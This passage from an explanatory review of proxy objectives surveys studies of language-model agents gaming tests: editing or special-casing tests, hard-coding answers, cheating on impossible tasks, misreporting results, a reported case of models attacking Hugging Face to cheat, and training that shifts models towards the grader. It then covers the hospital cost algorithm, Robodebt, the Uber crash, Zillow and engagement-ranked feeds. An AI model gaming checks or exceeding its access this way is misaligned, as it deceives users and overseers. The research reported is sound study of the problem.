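Researchers can also give already-trained language models tasks with loopholes and count how often the models exploit them. These studies provide weaker evidence about causes than training experiments do, because the researchers don't control the training, but they cover much more capable models. Many use programming tasks, where the proxy is a set of automated tests. The user wants software that works, but the agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) gets feedback only on whether its code passes the tests.

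Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether more capable models exploit loopholes more often.

### Training models to reason

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and a program checks only the format of the answers. Inventing a summary of the missing article counts as an exploit. In another, a customer service bot is supposed to give every customer a link for rating it, but it could leave the link out when a customer is angry.

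The study compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems that a model works through at length before it answers. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 32% rise would take a rate of 10% to 13.2%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training relied heavily on maths and coding problems.

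Greater ability may explain part of the rise, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect than training it to reason. All six models in that comparison exploited the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, made by Anthropic, did so at least as often with no reasoning.

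In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as finding the relevant entries in a large log file. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same base model but whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, a 23-fold difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a rise of only 56% between V3 and R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, so the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the exact models. Thaman also cautions that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

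General skill predicted exploit use poorly in the same tests. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of its tasks and used an exploit in 11.8% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and never used one. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completion rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

### When failing to generalise counts as an exploit

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models had a smaller "reward hacking gap", which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and the visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. For example, a database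 might pass visible tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, but fail a hidden test that groups the rows of a joined table.

The gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap nearly equalled the failure rate on the hidden ones. If two agents both pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 80% of the hidden tests while the other passes 50%, their gaps are 18 and 48 points. The smaller gap therefore mostly reflects better programming ability. Zhao and colleagues read the code and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together.

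Users still have reason to worry about the gap, because the visible tests make broken software look finished. The gap also grew with task length. For every tenfold increase in code, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one clear case of proxy failure, an agent had written a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. It eventually chose a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Further search had made the result useless as a compiler, while the model's capability stayed the same.

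Adding combinations of features to the visible tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but raised it by 25 points for the compiler.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) distinguished cheating from poor programming by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program could then pass only by violating the instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still passed 76% and 54% of the tasks in two sets based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

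This design measures skill at cheating as well as willingness to cheat. Suppose two models both try to cheat on 60% of the tasks. If the weaker one succeeds in 50% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, their measured cheating rates are 30% and 54%, though they are equally willing to cheat.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects on cheating. On one set of contest problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under the loosest instructions and in 1% under the strictest. On the software projects, when the agent was allowed to stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating by the OpenAI models therefore seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to give up.

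Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, point out that many of the "cheats" in these impossible tasks consisted of correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. Their own benchmark uses 154 contest problems, most of which have an honest solution. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-5 wrote answers to particular tests into its code 0.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, GPT-5 did so in four cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in three.

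The measured rate of exploits also depends on what counts as one. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote programs that used a shortcut to handle many of the test cases but didn't solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues treat this as a lesser fault, since such programs may be an honest best effort. Counting them as exploits would raise Claude's rate on the clear problems from 2.1% to 22.8%.

The researchers found no significant trend in the exploit rate over time across all the models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as ability rose, but the researchers warn that the exploits may have moved to harder tasks.

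### Why a fixed test can mislead

Suppose that every model cheats on one in five of the tasks it can't solve honestly. A model that can solve half of a fixed set of tasks will cheat on 10% of them, and a later model that can solve 90% will cheat on only 2%. But people will give the later model harder work. If it can solve only half of that, its cheating rate will be 10% again, even though its willingness to cheat hasn't changed.

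Two studies support the assumption that harder tasks lead models to exploit them more. Thaman made tasks harder by adding data and tightening limits, but left the same exploits available. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8%, though the Sonnet increase is too small to be reliable on its own.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games, such as a file with the answer or a bug that accepts illegal moves. Most models used the loopholes more as the games got harder. In the comparison of 12 models, a model's use of one kind of loophole predicted little about its use of another. For example, GPT-5.4-mini never opened the answer file but used a bug in 40% of its trials. Averaged over all the loopholes, the correlation between a model's exploit rate and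 its win rate in honest games is about 0.33, or about 0.08 without the weakest model.

The studies differ in what they count and in what they mean by capability:

| Study | What counts as an exploit | Measure of capability | Do more capable models exploit more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | A different shortcut in each of eight settings | Reasoning training; reasoning effort | Yes; slightly |
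| Thaman | Skipped steps, altered checks, use of leaked answers | Share of tasks completed | No clear link |
| Zhao and colleagues | Any gap between visible and hidden tests | MMLU score | No, less |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Score on the original tasks | Usually, but newer Claude models less |
| Gabor and colleagues | Answers written into the code, altered tests | Share of problems solved; release date | No clear trend |
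| Roth and colleagues | Use of a planted file or bug | Win rate in honest games | No clear link |

Differences between developers complicate all of these comparisons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest exploit rates in xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. A developer can train against cheating while making its models more capable, so a falling rate across releases may be due to that training rather than to greater capability. The model pairs from before and after reasoning training are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that reasoning training increases exploits.

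The opportunity to cheat affects how often models cheat at least as much as the choice of model does. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

### Frequency, sophistication and severity

A model may cheat less often than its predecessor but do it more cleverly or cause more damage. A model that cheats on 10% of tasks and wastes £1 each time costs its users 10p per task on average, while one that cheats on 1% of tasks but does £50 of damage each time costs them 50p.

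The most recent figures on how often models cheat vary widely with the setting. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the safety tests Anthropic ran on the model. According to the summary, the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5% respectively. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the same kind of instruction lowered the newer model's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the older model's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

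The rates are far lower in ordinary use. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. All of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some separate goal. The card also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

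*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the evidence on how often models exploit their tasks is mixed, but that exploits are becoming more sophisticated. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* the exception was Claude. Cursor also had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one set of software tasks, and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

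Rogero describes exploits becoming more sophisticated, from a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses to agents that work out which test they are taking and then search for its answers. These are striking cases rather than a representative sample, and recent agents also have internet access and tools that the boat lacked. But some of the exploits require many steps that a weaker model could not carry out, so the progression is hard to explain by greater opportunity alone.

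How much harm a model's cheating does depends on what the model can access. In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR wrote in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that the cheating it had seen was fairly harmless, because it was obvious and the models described it openly. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Agents also misreport their results in real coding sessions, so the problem isn't confined to tests.

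### Random errors and consistent ones

All these exploits suggest a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error fits that picture. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error.

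Suppose a user wants dinner at 7:00. An old booking system books 8:00 half the time and 9:00 the other half, so on average it is an hour and a half late. Its bias² is 2.25 and its variance is 0.25, so variance makes up 10% of the error. A new system books 6:30 or 7:30 with equal probability. Its average is right, so its error is 0.25, all of it variance. The new system is much better, and its results scatter no more than the old one's, but its error-incoherence is 100%, up from 10%.

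Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error came from variance on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, using a formula suited to each. The share from variance grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, even when comparing attempts at the same question. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

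That seriously challenges the idea that greater capability automatically turns errors into a coherent plan. It also affects the remedy, because averaging several independent answers reduces variance but not bias. Averaging also can't undo an action the system has already taken, such as paying for a non-refundable table.

The challenge is weaker for mis-specified objectives, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose objectives they considered sound. If the designers wrongly tell the booking system that the user wants dinner at 8:30, a perfect optimiser will book 8:30 every time. Its error is 2.25, all of it bias. Hägele and colleagues say that errors of this kind could come to dominate as more capable models eliminate other errors, and conclude that research on reward hacking and wrong goals becomes more important.

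Varied behaviour can also serve the same aim. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats in one set of impossible coding tasks into four methods, such as editing the tests or making every comparison come out as equal. GPT-5 and o3 each used all four regularly. Every method served to pass the tests, though the behaviour might seem erratic to someone who looked only at the methods.

### Knowing what people want

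People often object that warnings about capable systems with wrong goals require a system clever enough to do great harm but too stupid to recognise that nobody wants it. Dragan accepts that this objection has force against older worries. Around 2015, the concern was that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that someone valued it. Present-day language models have that information.

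Dragan replies, as with the assistant that took someone else's table, that training doesn't aim at what the model knows. Developers could try asking the model what people want and using its answers as the objective, which Dragan considers promising but not yet dependable. In one example, a model was asked about a plan to make people merely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked to explain its answer, but approved it when asked for only a yes or no.

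Dragan also says that the largest risks arise only if models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. The results on variance suggest that more capable models don't automatically have this ability, which is evidence against the more alarming version of the argument. Everyday exploits need only a few steps, so this evidence doesn't apply to them.

There is direct evidence that a model can identify its own cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding explains some cases. A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't prove that the model was considering the user's intention while it made the plan.

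Telling o3 what the user wanted made little difference in one of METR's tasks. It planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts under the original instructions, in 80% when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. When told that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease, it planned to cheat in 70%. Twenty attempts are too few to rank these instructions, but enough to show that none came close to eliminating the cheating. METR notes that o3 may have recognised that the story about the scientists was false, or treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

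Instructions worked better in *ImpossibleBench*, where the strictest wording cut o3's cheating rate on one set of problems from over 85% to 33%. o3's cheating also varied widely between METR's own tasks, from 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks to more than 43 times that rate on a set of AI research tasks. In the AI research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring program, and the tasks were probably harder too.

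Even a model that acts against what it knows the user wants might not be seeking reward. It might, for example, treat the grader's preferences as a good guide to the user's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by changing what a model believes. The researchers train the model on invented documents which state that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another. A model that seeks reward should then follow the grader, while one that serves its users should follow them instead.

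They applied the method to versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. This supports Dragan's argument, because the researchers had told the models what people wanted and further training still moved their behaviour towards the score. The result doesn't show how far the released o3 behaves this way, since safety training might weaken the tendency. Safety training might also only hide the tendency. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

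## Deployed decision systems with a wrong target or a wrong picture of people

The language models in those tests are far more capable than most software that makes decisions about people, and researchers had often planted the loopholes. Much simpler systems have done serious harm in ordinary use. Public records of four cases show fairly precisely the assumptions built into each system and what followed. The cases involve a score for choosing hospital patients, a formula for finding benefit debts, a self-driving test car, and a business that bought houses at prices based on its own forecasts.

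### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

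The hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

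Cost is a plausible proxy because sicker people usually need more treatment, but it reflects only the treatment they get. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes.

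Predicting cost more accurately would not solve this problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200, because she can't get to a specialist. A perfect predictor of cost would still give the second patient the lower score.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the cost predictions by race would have found little difference. The researchers found the gap only when they compared scores with medical records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed that the Black patients' illnesses were also more severe.

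To see how this affected who got places, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

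| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted cost was much better than selecting at random, since the top 3% had 10.5% of the active illnesses. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the commercial software selected, so they were also selected more often than they would have been at random. By the stricter definition, this wasn't a proxy failure. The harm came from using cost as the label when the same data could have supplied a better one.

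Doctors could have corrected the scores, but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, whereas the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the other data and the training method unchanged. As of 2019, they hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

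The number of illnesses is also a proxy. Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients who would gain most from the programme's extra appointments, and they may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the whole industry assumes the sickest patients gain most, because estimating the benefit to each patient is much harder.

### Robodebt and the even fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a reasonable target, which was to recover overpaid benefits, but it was based on a false assumption about how people earn money.

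Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services bridged the gap from 2015:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
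4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they didn't under-report.
5. If they don't prove it, demand repayment.

Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

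| | What happened | What the formula inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing but gets a demand for A$5,525. The formula also understates her income in the fortnights when she was picking fruit, by as much in total as it overstates it in the others, but this doesn't reduce her bill because she claimed no benefits while she was working.

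Spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year gives the right total but the wrong figure for every fortnight. It is the same mistake as booking dinner at 6:51 for someone who eats at six or nine. More years of tax records wouldn't correct it, but a few payslips would.

The formula worked for people with steady wages. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. The formula is especially likely to be wrong for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January has six months of benefits and six months of wages in the same tax year.

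The scheme also treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. Someone might not reply because the letter went to an old address or they no longer had the payslips. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some of those payslips were more than five years old.

One woman, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in court. The agency then asked her employers for their records and recalculated the debt as A$1.48. According to PPESydney, documents requested later showed that the agency had underpaid her by A$480.

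According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts with no legal basis, but some of these people had probably been overpaid and would also have been billed after an accurate check.

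### Why nobody stopped it sooner

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017, but that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded that it complied with the law. The scheme resumed and ended in late 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then stopped raising debts on averages alone, cancelled those it had already raised and promised refunds.

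Judges and investigators have since disagreed about how innocent the error was. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy was not convinced that the government had known the scheme was unlawful. InDaily's *Judge blasts 'shameful' Centrelink robodebt* (2021) reported his view that, "given the choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy", one should usually pick the stuff-up.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It also found that the proposal put to cabinet did not mention averaging, although another department had advised that it was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled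 the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer either person for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

The inquiry's evidence also reopened the compensation claim. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. A planned law would exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

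These findings suggest that Robodebt was more than a modelling error. People inside government had identified the false assumption before the scheme began, and the assumption stayed in place because others withheld what they knew. The formula produced the false debts, so a better one would have prevented them, while a more capable computer running the same formula would only have produced them faster.

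### Was Robodebt optimisation?

The Robodebt formula did the same calculation for everyone. It was not an optimiser, because it didn't search among options for the highest score. Robodebt therefore shows that a wrong model of people can cause mass harm without any optimisation pressure, if an institution applies it to enough people and acts on the results.

The case for calling the government an optimiser is stronger. The scheme began as one of four proposals for checking benefit payments, and went to cabinet's spending committee as one of 51 proposals from one minister. If such a committee favours proposals with large projected savings, a method that produces false debts will look attractive, because every false debt counts as money to recover. Averaging adds A$5,525 to the projected savings for the fruit picker, while an accurate method adds nothing.

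Robodebt is only suggestive evidence of optimisation. The Royal Commission concluded that the projected savings were unreal, as one would expect if the committee had selected on a flawed proxy. But an estimate can be too high for other reasons, and the finding doesn't show that ministers chose averaging over a more accurate method because averaging was projected to save more.

### A test car that did not expect people to cross

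A planner uses its model of people to choose actions from moment to moment, so it may have only seconds to correct an error. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

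The software predicted where an object would go from its recent movements and, for most kinds of object, a typical goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crossing. It could still predict that other pedestrians would cross the road, but only from their movements, and only if it had continuously recognised them as pedestrians.

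The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movements.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between staying still and along the next lane |
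| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time as she steadily crossed the road, but the software failed to predict that she would keep crossing.

Once the software predicted a collision, its emergency rules made matters worse. Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly it could brake. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator during that second. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, instead of braking as hard as possible to reduce the impact. Uber had added the delay because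 false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason.

By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. It was about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction about a second and a half earlier could therefore have been enough for the car to stop in time.

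The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. According to records, a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

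But the operator's distraction also reflects a wrong model of people. Uber relied on a person to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself safely. The NTSB calls the inattention that usually results "automation complacency", and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber's staff knew that pedestrians cross the road outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and their training included scenarios with them. But the software's rules for assigning goals to pedestrians assumed that people cross only at crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times without revealing the error.

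After the crash, Uber made several changes:

- The software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and it kept the record of an object's movements when its classification changed.
- It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only reduce the impact.
- Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched this off during automated driving, and now left it on.
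- Two people rode in each car, and tests ran at no more than 25 miles an hour instead of 45.

In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. In Volvo's simulations of its own braking system, the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, and Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the results suggest that better perception and prediction can reduce this kind of error. Better prediction would not fix a hospital score that predicts the wrong thing.

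### A house buyer that trusted its forecasts

The American property company Zillow started Zillow Offers in 2018 with the clear objective of buying houses, renovating them and selling them at a profit. To make an offer, the company had to predict what a house would sell for months later, so forecasting errors led to bad purchases.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. The business had lost about $304 million in three months, after paying more for homes than Zillow now expected to sell them for (Michigan Public, 2021). It had bought 9,680 homes in that time and sold only 3,032. House prices had risen steeply before the announcement, so the loss is hard to blame on a general collapse in prices.

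**Zillow's forecasts of the whole market may have been wrong.** Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company struggled to forecast prices more than six months ahead. Overestimating price growth by 4 percentage points would mean overpaying by about $16,000 for a $400,000 house.

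**Sellers may have accepted the offers that were too high.** Suppose Zillow's forecasts are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000, and owners know what their houses are worth and accept any offer above that. Zillow then buys half the houses it bids for and overpays by about $16,000 on average. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting.

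The two explanations can produce the same loss, but they have different remedies. Overpayment caused by sellers' choices is steady across thousands of houses, so Zillow could subtract it from its bids, although lower bids would attract fewer sellers. An error about the whole market affects every house at once, so buying more houses doesn't average it out. Barton complained of volatility, which fits a market-wide error better. A direct test would examine the houses whose owners refused an offer. Zillow would have bid too much for those houses as well if the whole forecast was too high, but too little if sellers' choices caused the loss.

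**Slow renovation may have contributed.** In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). This is compatible with the other explanations, because the longer a house waits for repairs, the further ahead Zillow has to forecast its price. Zillow also said the business needed too much capital, which might have been reason enough to close it even with better forecasts.

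Zillow planned to cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400 and to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion. The harm fell mostly on its investors and staff, while homeowners who sold to it at inflated prices gained. The error came to light quickly because Zillow learned the true price of a house whenever it sold one. A hospital that ranks patients by cost gets no similar feedback about the needs it has missed.

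### What case records leave open

Four documented failures don't show how common such failures are, because case studies don't give the total number of systems. Four failures would be alarming among forty systems but might be a good record among forty thousand. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* likewise lists crashes, so it can't show how many trips ended safely or how many pedestrians the same software nearly hit.

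The known cases are also unusual because someone could obtain the evidence. For Robodebt, the government had to produce more than 958,000 documents, and the inquiry heard 115 witnesses, according to *Tasmanian Times*' *Report* (2023). Obermeyer and colleagues had rare access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective. Most such algorithms are proprietary, and outsiders can usually document a disparity but not explain it. The record therefore probably lacks failures that drew little attention, as well as the many wrong assumptions that did no harm and so gave nobody a reason to investigate.

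The evidence that an error was widespread is strongest for the health algorithm. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools. Other products therefore probably had the same bias, although its size could vary with the patients and with how each hospital used the scores.

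It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Robodebt should be compared with slower, more accurate checks, rather than with no debt collection at all. Those checks would have found fewer debts, and probably some real ones. Uber's car might have stopped if the software had expected people to cross anywhere, if the operator had looked up, or if Volvo's automatic braking had been switched on. Because any of these changes might have prevented the death, there is no simple way to say how much of the blame belongs to the software's assumptions about pedestrians.

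Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison because they could rerun the selection with a different label. This could show who would have got a place, but not whose health would have improved. Measuring the effect on health would require an experiment that randomly assigns patients to different selection rules. Hospitals rarely run such experiments, but companies that rank posts by engagement can easily do so by showing different versions of a feed to randomly chosen users.

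## Feeds and assistants tuned to clicks and approval

When social media companies test two versions of a feed on randomly chosen users, they judge which did better mainly by engagement, meaning what people clicked on, watched and replied to. They rely on these actions because they can record them, but can't record whether people were glad they did them.

On Twitter, now called X, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A ranking algorithm chooses which posts each user sees. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as of April 2023, when it predicted how likely the user was to engage with each post in ten ways, such as reposting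 it, replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes.

This method assumes that people engage with what they want to see. The booking system relied on the same assumption when it inferred from a tired user's Thursday choices that the user loved noodles.

### Users who scroll for longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the paper's model aims only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misunderstanding them rather than from a need to sell advertising.

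Their model gives each user a considered side, which decides whether to open the app and when it has seen enough, and an impulsive side, which reaches for the next post. It uses four numbers:

- **v** is the value of a post to the considered side while it still wants more.
- **W** is what the user could have gained by doing something else instead.
- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the considered side still wants more.
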